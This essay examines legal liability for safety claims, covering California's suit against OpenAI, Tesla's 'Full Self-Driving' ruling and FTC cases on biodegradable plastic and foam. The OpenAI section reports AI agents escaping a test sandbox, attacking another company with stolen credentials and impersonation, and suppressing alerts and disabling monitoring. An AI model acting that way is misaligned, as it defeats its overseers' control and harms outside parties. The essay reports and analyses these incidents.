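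Timing is also a problem for the state, because OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and an engineer could reasonably have believed in June that the sandbox was secure. The alleged warning signs therefore matter more than the escape itself. If OpenAI had evidence that agents were getting out and kept assuring the public that they were contained, the unknown flaw would not excuse it. In July, OpenAI wrote that the incident showed a need to strengthen monitoring during internal testing. This supports the state on one point, but a company can admit that its monitoring needs improvement without having lied about it.

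### Legal grounds and penalties

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statutes. Vinyas (2026) breaks down the complaint in *Vinyas's Shortform* and describes three kinds of claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The state alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance, unfairly by developing highly capable models without matching safeguards, and fraudulently through its safety statements and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials.

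To prove fraud under this law, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive. That may be one reason to prefer the older law to SB 53, which protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, some of them made in press releases and letters, could count as commercial speech. By the same reasoning, a blog post about sandboxes could be commercial speech if OpenAI wrote it partly to reassure customers. OpenAI could object that statements about internal testing are not advertising, but a similar argument failed in Nike's case.

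The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger anyone with an internet-connected device, which could be true even if OpenAI had never mentioned safety. California could therefore win the case without a ruling on whether "constant oversight" was false.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged wrongdoing. It also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is much less than SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but a court can count a very large number of violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted well over 100,000 violations.

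### "Over 80" losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Like many safety claims, this figure is hard to interpret without a definition of the incidents counted and the total number of tests. An agent that fetched one forbidden file and hundreds of agents that attacked another company might each count as one loss of control. And 80 incidents in 1,000 tests would be a much higher rate than 80 in 10 million.

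*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". A listener might assume that the other 79 were comparable, and a list of what each agent did, how long it was out of control and who noticed would show whether they were. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding that kind of detail and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

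### OpenAI's answer

On the day of the filing, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said that since the break-in OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also described the company's dealings with the attorney general's office as constructive, which the state disputes.

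This was a press statement, not a legal defense, and it did not address whether the earlier assurances were accurate. The point about other labs is a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it could backfire as a defense. If every major lab knew that models might escape their tests, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI could not have foreseen an escape.

### Florida, eight more states and a group of nonprofits

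Florida sued first, on June 1, before the break-in. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit has ten counts, names OpenAI's chief executive personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI released a product that encourages self-harm and violence "while falsely assuring users it was safe". The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, which normally applies to defective goods. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* says it is unclear whether such claims will work for software whose output varies with every conversation.

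*Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) describes coordinated suits filed on October 14 by Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The suits concern ChatGPT's users, especially children, more than the owners of hacked computers. The states object to phrases such as "safe by default" and to the promise of "limits" on risky requests. They also say it is deceptive to advertise that ChatGPT can do complicated work without human oversight. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it would keep adding safeguards.

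OpenAI has a plausible puffery defense for "safe" on its own. The defense is weaker for "safe by default", which suggests that certain protections are on unless someone turns them off. The states could check that by opening a new account. The promise of "limits" is hard to refute because one blocked request would show that some limit exists.

On November 12, a group of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same California law that the state used four days later. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that the groups want to block the companies from developing AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' warnings. It quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate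 of a roughly 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether any of the statements in these suits was deceptive.

### Does liability reward vagueness?

A company's lawyer could conclude from these cases that vague claims are legally safer than precise ones. Pieces and Workado got into trouble over precise figures, while Papa John's kept its slogan because nobody could measure it. Frank estimates of danger are also risky, as the nonprofits' suit shows, because plaintiffs can use them as evidence that a company knew about the danger.

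OpenAI is in a similar position because California's case uses the company's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside OpenAI had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence does not mean they had none. A developer that had the same failures but did not disclose them would be harder to sue.

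A company can have a strong financial incentive to keep its claims vague. Suppose a precise claim brings in $300,000 more in sales than a vague one, but has a 10 percent chance of turning out false, which would cost the company $5 million. The expected loss of $500,000 exceeds the extra sales, so the company does better with the vague claim, even though the precise one is probably true.

Vague claims also carry some legal risk, which the calculation leaves out. The October suits attack broad phrases as well as specific ones, and a California ruling against Tesla over its driver-assistance marketing shows that a vague phrase can still mislead. The FTC also warns advertisers against broad, unqualified environmental claims. If the vague claim carried a 5 percent chance of the same $5 million loss, it would cost $250,000 on average, so the precise claim would be slightly better at $200,000 after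 the extra sales.

Buyers can also give companies more reason to be precise, as when a hospital refuses to buy software without a defined error rate. But few customers are large enough to insist on one, and the public, which bears much of the risk from an escaped model, isn't a party to the contract.

The objection is therefore largely right about a system that punishes false figures and leaves everything else to the company, but it is a weak argument for tolerating false figures. If Workado could advertise 98 percent accuracy without evidence, a competitor that truthfully advertised 90 percent would lose customers to it, and buyers would have no reason to believe either number.

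### Required disclosure and honest mistakes

Lawmakers could keep companies from being vague by requiring them to publish certain facts, and could make precise statements less risky by protecting good-faith mistakes. SB 53 already does some of both. Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

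Protection for reasonable mistakes greatly reduces the expected loss in the earlier calculation. If only one in ten false claims was dishonest or careless, the chance of a penalty falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and the expected loss from $500,000 to $50,000. The precise claim then becomes the better choice even if vague claims carry no risk.

Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when the law limits their liability. In 1995, Congress limited companies' liability for forecasts that came with meaningful warnings or that the company did not know were false. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that technology and drug companies published more forecasts in the following year. However, financial forecasts differ from safety tests, and the protection has also encouraged boilerplate warnings.

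SB 53 requires too little. A company has to summarize its results but not state the six parts of each claim or what would show that it was wrong. It also doesn't have to disclose escapes during testing that fall outside the reporting rule. A stronger law could require every large developer to publish a count of such escapes, using a common definition, along with the number of tests. OpenAI's 80 incidents could then be compared with its competitors' counts, and its complaint about being singled out would be easier to assess.

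Such a law might face a constitutional challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation. It found that parts of the law probably violated the companies' free speech rights by compelling them to express views on controversial subjects. Courts more readily uphold required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A law requiring companies to report the number of escapes should therefore be easier to defend than one requiring their opinion on how dangerous a model is.

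The protection for honest mistakes also needs conditions, or companies will use it to excuse carelessness. A company could qualify by testing before it publishes, stating what would refute the claim, keeping its records and correcting errors promptly. With invented details, OpenAI might have written this before July:

> Our sandbox for hacking tests has one outside connection, a service that downloads software. In May 2026, an outside team spent ten days trying to get out through it and failed. If a model reaches the internet, our monitoring alerts an engineer within one hour. We will publicly disclose any escape within 15 days of discovering it.

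The break-in would have shown that the sentence about the alert was false, but not the report of the ten-day test. A court could forgive OpenAI for not knowing about the flaw in its download service. It would be much less likely to forgive OpenAI for promising an alert if, as the state alleges, the company had already missed or ignored weeks of signs that its agents were getting out.

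## "Self-driving": the SAE levels and the Tesla ruling

The court that hears California's case against OpenAI may have to decide what "constant oversight" means, because no standard defines it. California was better placed when it challenged Tesla over the name "Full Self-Driving", because engineers had already agreed on how to describe what a car does and what its driver does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, contains their definitions. SAE, an association of engineers, issued the first version in January 2014 and wrote the current one jointly with ISO, the international standards body. The standard uses six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for full automation, instead of words such as "autonomous" and "self-driving".

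### How a feature gets its level

SAE breaks driving into tasks, such as steering, controlling speed, and watching for hazards and responding to them, but doesn't count choosing the destination as one of them. A feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something fails, and whether the feature works in all conditions or only some.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
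|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

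The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car can steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and correct the car's mistakes. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system signals them to. At Level 4, the person may fall asleep, because the car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

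SAE calls the conditions a system is built for, such as the type of road, weather, time of day and speed, its "operational design domain". In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A level means little without these conditions. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because driving on a closed track is easy, much easier than what a Level 3 car must do on open roads in bad weather. SAE therefore says that an accurate description of any feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has to give both the level and the conditions.

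### The words SAE advises against

SAE found that people use "self-driving" in at least three ways: for a car with no driver present, for a car in which nobody is driving, and for a car whose system does any part of the driving. In the last sense, a car is self-driving if it has adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead.

"Autonomous" has similar problems. Some people reserve it for Level 5 and others apply it to every level. It also implies that a system needs no outside help, although some automated cars depend on data from elsewhere. According to SAE Update (2022), the association's magazine, SAE has advised against the word since the first version of J3016. SAE also rejects "unmanned", which could describe an empty car or one driven remotely, and "robotic", which could describe any automation. It avoids saying that a driver "has control", because lawyers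 and engineers mean different things by "control".

However, the advice covers only the vocabulary for describing a feature. J3016 expressly allows brand names, and companies use the standard voluntarily. A carmaker could follow all of it in its engineering documents and still sell a Level 2 feature as "Autopilot".

### What a level makes falsifiable

A company's claim that its robotaxi is Level 4 is false if remote staff sometimes have to take over when the system fails. SAE gives a nearly identical example of a Level 3 feature. A carmaker also can't call a feature Level 3 if its design requires the driver to watch the road constantly, and anyone can check the owner's manual for that instruction.

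Evidence from the road is much less decisive. SAE says that no set of tests can conclusively verify a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 5 car that meets a road it can't handle does not automatically drop to Level 4. SAE still counts a person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car as ready to take over. This rule makes sense, because otherwise a driver's duties would change with every malfunction. But it also lets a manufacturer answer most counterexamples by pointing to its intentions, which outsiders can't observe.

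J3016 therefore supplies about half of a complete claim. It identifies the object as a single feature while switched on, because the same car may have Level 1 cruise control and Level 4 parking. It defines the property as the division of driving tasks between the driver and the system, and it calls for the conditions to be stated. It has no measure of how well the system performs its tasks, no threshold for adequate performance, and no role for an outside checker.

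An SAE level therefore doesn't measure safety. Two robotaxi fleets could both be Level 4 even if one crashed a hundred times as often as the other. SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" just because it falls short of a particular level. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator began investigating 58 incidents involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, including 14 crashes. Incidents such as running a red light do not change a feature's level.

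A safety claim needs a separate number, and the evidence to support it can take a long time to collect. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death to support a claim that its death rate is lower. Less serious crashes are more common, so a company could test a claim about those much sooner.

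### Criticisms of the levels

A common complaint is that the numbers look like a ranking, so buyers assume Level 3 is better than Level 2. SAE replies that the levels are categories, and that a higher number does not imply more merit or more sophisticated technology. This is correct as a matter of definition, but SAE numbered the categories by how much the system does, so readers understandably see a ranking. SAE also forbids fractions such as 2.5, because they would blur who is responsible for what. Carmakers and suppliers advertise "Level 2+" anyway, which is as unclear as the plus sign in Google's security levels.

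Level 3 worries researchers who study attention, because people are allowed to stop watching and then have to drive again at short notice. SAE answers that they only have to be "receptive", as someone can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. It says the car should keep driving for "at least several seconds" after prompting the driver to take over, which is too vague to test. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping is more precise, generally giving the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins an emergency stop.

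The most important practical criticism concerns who assigns the level. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a company can avoid the rules for automated vehicles by calling its system Level 2 while developing it to do much more. Tesla, for example, told California regulators in 2020 that its city-street driving feature was Level 2, so it did not need the state's permit for testing autonomous vehicles. J3016 addresses this in part, because under its definitions a feature intended to be Level 4 does not become Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises the prototype. But that helps regulators only if they can establish the manufacturer's intent.

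SAE has revised the standard several times. The first version used "driving mode" for the operating conditions, a phrase SAE later dropped as imprecise. For the 2021 edition, SAE worked with ISO experts from nine countries on what it called common concerns with earlier versions. They added terms and clarified others that people often misunderstood, but the manufacturer still assigns the level. ISO's version of J3016, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is now due for another revision.

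### California's accusation

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, and can suspend those licenses for misleading advertising. In July 2022 it filed *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc*, which challenged the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and two descriptions on Tesla's website. One said the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat." The other said that if owners got in and said nothing, the car would look up the destination in their calendar and take them there.

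The DMV alleged that these statements presented the cars as autonomous, which they were not. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California's Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025), Tesla's system was Level 2 because it needed constant supervision. So "no action required" was false of the cars Tesla was selling, regardless of what people took "self-driving" to mean.

### Tesla's defenses

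Tesla relied mainly on its disclaimers. Its website said the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous." In a later court filing quoted in KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026), Tesla argued that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing such statements repeatedly.

The DMV answered that the disclaimer contradicted the advertising and so "does not cure the violation." This argument is persuasive for "Full Self-Driving", because a qualification can narrow a claim, as it could have for Workado's AI-text detector, but can't reverse the claim and leave it true. The defense is stronger for "Autopilot", since an airplane's autopilot also needs a pilot.

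Tesla's own evidence did not help it much. Electrek's highly critical *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla commissioned a poll in which the systems' names left about a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. Most buyers apparently understood, but a third is a large share to be unsure whether they have to watch the road.

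Tesla also argued that "capability" referred to the future. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla's lawyers said the cars would be able to drive themselves after software updates. No observation could refute that promise without a date, because Tesla could always say that the right update had not arrived yet. By contrast, when Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted in 2016 that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, everyone could see that it did not. The product's name contained no deadline, so it remained in use after the prediction failed.

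Tesla had used "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 without any objection from the state, and it argued that this amounted to implicit approval. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* reports this argument and two others, that the names were "aspirational" and that banning them would violate Tesla's right to free speech. The state's long silence is a fair reason for a lighter penalty, but it doesn't affect whether the names were accurate. Calling the names "aspirational" comes close to a puffery defense, which is hard to sustain for a car that supposedly needs "no action" from its driver. On free speech, the DMV cited precedents holding that the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech.

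### The ruling and what Tesla changed

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sent the DMV a proposed decision on November 20. The judge found that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, while "Full Self-Driving Capability" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual." A company can therefore break the law by exploiting a word's misleading meaning, even if the word also has a defensible one.

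The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on December 16 but softened the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales. Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

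In January 2026, Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. It also replaced Full Self-Driving's one-time price of $8,000 with a $99 monthly subscription, so new customers no longer pay in advance for a capability that may arrive years later. On February 17, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licenses.

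Four days earlier, however, Tesla had asked a state court to overturn the ruling. The company complains that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor. The case still appears to be pending.

Buyers have had more trouble than the regulator in challenging Tesla's claims. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had allowed Tesla customers in California to sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports. Even a false claim can be hard to sue over when a company publishes it in many versions and places. The customers have asked the full court to reconsider.

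### What the standard contributed

J3016 gave the DMV a fixed standard for judging Tesla's claims. Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla's Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* notes that California law treats only vehicles at Level 3 or higher as autonomous, and that the DMV's legal expert served on SAE's committee for automated driving. Tesla could not easily dispute that its system was Level 2, because it had relied on that classification to stay outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. It was telling customers that the car was fully self-driving while telling regulators that a person had to drive it.

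The SAE standard could not show what buyers took the names to mean. One of the meanings SAE lists for "self-driving" fits a Level 2 car, though the word "Full" makes that reading implausible. Neither of the DMV's announcements about the ruling mentions the levels. The DMV might well have won on the phrase "no action required" alone, but because of the levels, it didn't have to argue at length about what the car could do.

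The names lasted for a decade partly because J3016 never applied to them. Engineers and regulators used its levels, but customers saw the brand names, and no rule required Tesla to print "Level 2" beside "Full Self-Driving". Enforcement was also slow. The DMV began investigating in 2021, about seven years after Autopilot appeared, and took more than four years to reach a decision. In 2022, during the investigation, California passed a law that, unlike J3016, covers the impression a name makes on a buyer. It prohibits names for driver-assistance features that would lead a reasonable person to believe a car drives itself.

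Tesla's regulators had a vocabulary for the driver's role, but AI companies' claims of human oversight have no equivalent. SAE distinguishes a driver who supervises by watching and correcting the system, a person who only has to be receptive to an alarm, and a passenger who has no duties. Someone who approves every action of a coding agent is supervising it, while someone who steps in only after software has blocked several actions is closer to the person in a Level 3 car, yet a company can call both "human oversight". Levels for AI agents would at least make clear to customers which job they had taken on, but would not measure how well people do it, and the experiments on human reviewers suggest that many do it badly. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it would still count as a supervisor, just as SAE still counts a sleeping person in a Level 3 car as ready to drive.

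## "Biodegradable" and "self-extinguishing": when the test does not match use

A laboratory can measure whether a plastic bag rots, whereas nobody can prove an SAE level by driving the car, because the level records what the manufacturer designed. In the early 2010s, the FTC accused several American companies of deception for calling their plastic "biodegradable", although they had laboratory reports to support the word. The laboratories had tested the plastic under conditions it would rarely meet after disposal.

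### The Green Guides

Almost everything biodegrades eventually, including ordinary plastic, so a claim that something is "biodegradable" is almost impossible to refute. The FTC narrows the term in its Green Guides, which are non-binding guidance on the environmental advertising claims it is likely to treat as deceptive. In the 1996 version, the FTC asked for evidence that an item would break down completely "within a reasonably short period of time after customary disposal." In 2012 it set that period at one year.

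The rule covers unqualified claims, which use the word "biodegradable" without further explanation. Under the text the FTC (2014) applied during the plastics cases, such a claim is deceptive for ordinary trash that does not decompose completely within a year. The claim is always deceptive for items that people usually send to a landfill, an incinerator or a recycling plant, because nothing there will decompose completely in that time.

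The place of disposal matters as much as the deadline. In one of the Guides' examples, a company buries its trash bags in soil, finds that they decompose in the presence of water and oxygen, and calls them degradable. The claim is deceptive because people don't bury trash bags in soil. A company may label a fiber flowerpot "biodegradable" because gardeners plant it with the flower and it decomposes during the growing season. The same material could therefore be labeled honestly in one product and deceptively in another.

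A company whose product fails the rule can still qualify its claim by stating how quickly and how completely the product degrades where it usually ends up.

### Golf tees, food boxes and rebar caps

In October 2013 the FTC announced six enforcement actions. Five concerned plastics with additives that were supposed to make them biodegradable. CHAMP sold golf tees containing an additive from ECM BioFilms. Clear Choice Housewares described its food containers as "quickly biodegradable in landfills" (FTC, 2013). Carnie Cap claimed that its plastic caps, which cover steel bars on building sites, were "100%" biodegradable. The sixth company, AJM Packaging, made paper products and paid $450,000 for violating a 1994 order, according to the law firm Bryan Cave (2013). The plastics companies faced no immediate fines.

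The FTC (2014) finalized its orders against CHAMP, Clear Choice and Carnie Cap in January. A fourth order, against a manufacturer of shopping bags, followed in May. Several of the companies had relied on a laboratory test, ASTM D5511. Under the fourth order, as summarized in *FTC Approves Final Order on Deceptive Biodegradable Plastics Claims* (2014), the bag manufacturer may not use D5511 to support an unqualified claim or any claim that goes beyond the test's results. Any test it uses instead must simulate the place of disposal.

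All four companies settled, so the FTC never had to prove these charges. ECM BioFilms fought, and its case produced a full record of what the test could show.

### How ASTM D5511 works

D5511, a test method published by the standards organization ASTM, measures how much of a plastic microbes break down without oxygen. A laboratory seals a plastic sample in an oxygen-free vessel with material full of microbes and keeps it at 37 or 52 degrees Celsius. Microbes that digest the plastic turn its carbon into carbon dioxide and methane. The laboratory measures the gas, subtracts the amount given off by a vessel without plastic, and divides the carbon in the remainder by the carbon in the sample to get the percentage biodegraded. The test is valid only if a control material known to biodegrade reaches 70 percent within 30 days.

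For plastic in a landfill, D5511 is the best approximation available, according to Judge Stranch (2017), in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. But Shahrasbi (2019), in *Consumers, Plastic, and What It Means To Be "Biodegradable"*, points out that a landfill in Florida is warmer than one in Alaska and wetter than one in Arizona, and that conditions differ even within a single site. The test can also understate how much the plastic would biodegrade in a landfill, because the microbes' waste products build up in the test vessel and limit how long the test can run, so it may end before the microbes have done all they could.

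The protocol itself restricts claims to the numerical result, rules out unqualified "biodegradable" claims, and forbids extrapolation past the end of the test.

One of ECM's results shows how much depends on that last rule. Over 900 days, 49.28 percent of a plastic with ECM's additive biodegraded, compared with 0.1152 percent of the same plastic without it. If decomposition continued at a constant speed, all the plastic would be gone 900 / 0.4928 = 1,826 days, or five years, after the test began. If the microbes instead consumed a constant share of whatever was left, 99 percent would be gone after about 17 years. If they had already eaten everything they could digest, the other half would never decompose. The measurement is consistent with all three possibilities, and it was made in a heated vessel. One expert in the case estimated that ECM plastic would take 30 to 100 years to decompose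 in a landfill.

### The fight over ECM BioFilms

From about 2009, ECM advertised that plastic made with its additive would "fully biodegrade" in a landfill within nine months to five years. The claim was falsifiable, and every expert at the trial, including ECM's own, agreed that it was false.

After the FTC revised the Green Guides, ECM added an asterisk to "biodegradable" and said that the plastic would biodegrade "in some period greater than a year." That claim is almost impossible to refute, because it would be true even if the plastic took two thousand years to biodegrade.

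The harder question was what "biodegradable" means when used without qualification. In the initial decision that the FTC (2015) published, an administrative law judge at the agency accepted the scientists' definition, which requires only that living organisms break a material down, with no deadline and no requirement that they finish. He found that, by this definition, ECM's tests were competent evidence and the claim was not deceptive. He also found no proof that consumers took the word to mean complete decomposition within a year.

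The FTC's commissioners overruled him on the unqualified word "biodegradable" that October, relying on two surveys. Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale, collected nearly 29,000 answers online for the agency, each to one of 60 questions. The table shows the share of people who thought an item would fully decompose within five years.

| Item | Without the label | With a "biodegradable" label |
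|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 13% | 44–49% |
| Plastic food container | 16% | 44% |
| Plastic bag | 21% | 41% |

Some people believe that any plastic bag will rot within five years. Subtracting their share, measured with unlabeled items, leaves an effect of 20 to 36 percentage points for the label alone. Courts have upheld findings of deception when 10 to 15 percent of buyers were misled.

ECM's own expert, David Stewart, called 400 people on landlines and asked how long something biodegradable takes to decompose. Of those who answered with a number and a unit of time, 64 percent said five years or less. Those 92 people were 23 percent of the whole sample, which implies that only about 144 of the 400 gave a usable answer. Because most people gave no definite time, the survey is weak evidence for any deadline. But ECM had praised Stewart's methods throughout the case, and the appeals court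 held that his survey was sufficient evidence against the company even without Frederick's.

ECM argued that these consumers were unreasonable, because nothing biodegrades in a landfill within five years. The court answered that deception depends on the public's impression, whatever scientists think of it. It added that ECM itself had promised plastics manufacturers biodegradation within five years, and that some of them had printed the figure on their products.

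### One year or five

The commissioners' order let ECM call its plastic "biodegradable" without qualification if it would decompose completely within five years. The limit is one year in both the Green Guides and the May 2014 order against the bag manufacturer. So ECM could use the word for a plastic that took three years to decompose, but the bag manufacturer could not. The National Law Review observed that the FTC appeared to be retreating from its own standard.

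ECM complained that it had prepared to contest a one-year reading and then lost on a five-year one. The court rejected this because the FTC's lawyers had said before, during and after the trial that they meant close to one year, "or at least within 5 years." That may be adequate notice for a lawsuit, but it does not meet Popper's demand that people settle the criteria of refutation beforehand. The shift also changed what the evidence meant, since the trial judge had used Stewart's survey to reject the one-year reading and the commissioners used it to support the five-year one.

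Shahrasbi objects to any definition of "biodegradable" based on time alone, because banana peels, orange peels and paper do not always break down completely within a year of customary disposal, and hardly anyone would call them non-biodegradable. She proposes that the government choose one scientific method and require every company to use it. People could then compare products, which they can't do when each company picks its own laboratory and test duration. But the required test could still differ from conditions in a landfill, and if it did, it would mislead everyone in the same way.

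The order against ECM handles the mismatch between test and use better than the disputed deadline does. ECM may use D5511 results in a qualified claim if it reports only what the laboratory found and states the test conditions. It could, for instance, advertise that 49 percent of its plastic biodegraded in 900 days in a heated, oxygen-free laboratory vessel, while stating that this does not mean the rest will biodegrade. ECM would still have to address contrary evidence. It cited 19 tests in its favor, while the FTC cited 13 that allegedly showed no effect, and the appeals court did not have to decide between them.

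### Foam that put itself out

Four decades earlier, the FTC had dealt with a more dangerous case of the same kind. Manufacturers marketed polyurethane and polystyrene foam, used to insulate buildings, as "non-burning" or "self-extinguishing". In 1973 the agency brought a complaint against about two dozen of them, their trade association (the Society of the Plastics Industry) and ASTM. *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973), in Materials Engineering, reported the complaint that August.

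The words came from ASTM's tests. In one, D1692, a technician laid a strip of foam about six inches long on a wire mesh and held a gas flame to one end for a minute. If the burning stopped before it reached a mark near the far end, the foam counted as "self-extinguishing by this test." Any competent laboratory could repeat the result. Manufacturers' advertising tended to leave out "by this test", much as a reader might shorten "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit" to "most aligned model to date".

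A small strip of foam burning in the open loses heat to the air, and the flame may well go out. When foam covers the walls and ceiling of a room, the burning surfaces heat one another. Foam also insulates, so the heat stays at the surface and the fire can spread very fast. The result on the mesh was accurate, but a builder choosing insulation needed to know how the foam would burn in a room.

ASTM did not sell foam, but it published the test through committees that included manufacturers, and the results were worded like a promise about how foam would behave in a real fire. A result given only in inches burned would have been harder to use in advertising.

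### The 1974 consent orders and the caveats

The manufacturers and their association settled in November 1974. The FTC's decision, *Society of the Plastics Industry* (volume 84 of its reports), required them to stop using "non-burning", "self-extinguishing" and similar terms. Anyone who quoted a numerical flame-spread rating had to add that the number did not reflect the hazard in an actual fire. The manufacturers also agreed to pay for a five-year, $5 million research program on how foam burns. *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (Building Official and Code Administrator, 1974) drew building inspectors' attention to another term of the settlement, a hazard alert to people who used the products. As is usual in a settlement, the companies admitted nothing, and no court ruled on whether the tests had misled buyers.

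ASTM removed the labels from its small flame tests, which then reported times and distances, and later withdrew D1692. Its fire standards now carry a caveat that they measure how a material responds to heat and flame under controlled conditions, which alone is not an assessment of fire hazard. The chemical industry has adopted similar language. The American Chemistry Council advises treating foam insulation as combustible whether or not it contains fire retardants. Its *Flexible Polyurethane Foams (FPFs) Used in Upholstered Furniture and Bedding* accepts small tests for screening materials and developing products, but not for predicting what happens in a real fire.

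Caveats like these sometimes change decisions. When UMTA, the federal agency then responsible for city transit, was drafting recommendations on fire safety, commenters pointed out that the National Fire Protection Association described several of its tests as research tools. UMTA replaced those tests with two from ASTM. It also recorded an expert's objection to relying on full-scale tests, such as burning a whole room, because they give little information about single components and their results apply only to the conditions reached in the test.

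Building codes have been slower to change. ASTM E84, the source of the flame-spread rating, mounts the sample on the ceiling of a long tunnel with a gas flame at one end. Asbestos-cement board scores 0 and red oak 100. American codes allow foam insulation to score up to 75 (Hoff 2013). According to the Green Science Policy Institute's *Improved Flammability Standards for Fire Safety and Health* (2018), a 2012 review by Babrauskas and colleagues found no correlation between E84 results and the time to flashover, the moment when nearly everything in a room ignites. The institute has a stake because it campaigns against flame retardants, but the 1974 disclaimer had acknowledged the same gap between ratings and real fires.

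In December 1978 the FTC tried to go beyond single cases by proposing a rule on product standards and certification in all industries. The record grew to about 90,000 pages, with testimony from 200 witnesses. Schroeder (1981), in *Procedures for Standards and Certification Rulemaking*, announced that because of a law Congress had since passed, the FTC could no longer make general rules against deceptive practices in this area, only rules about unfair competition. The FTC could still pursue individual companies, as it later did over D5511.

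### Banning the word

Some words are too broad for any test to support. Companies that follow ISO 14021, the international standard for environmental claims about their own products, may not use vague terms that suggest a general benefit, such as "environmentally friendly", "green" or "non-polluting". They also may not claim to have achieved sustainability, because no definitive method exists for measuring it. They may call a product "degradable", but only with a specific test method that specifies the extent and duration of the degradation and suits the way people are likely to dispose of the product.

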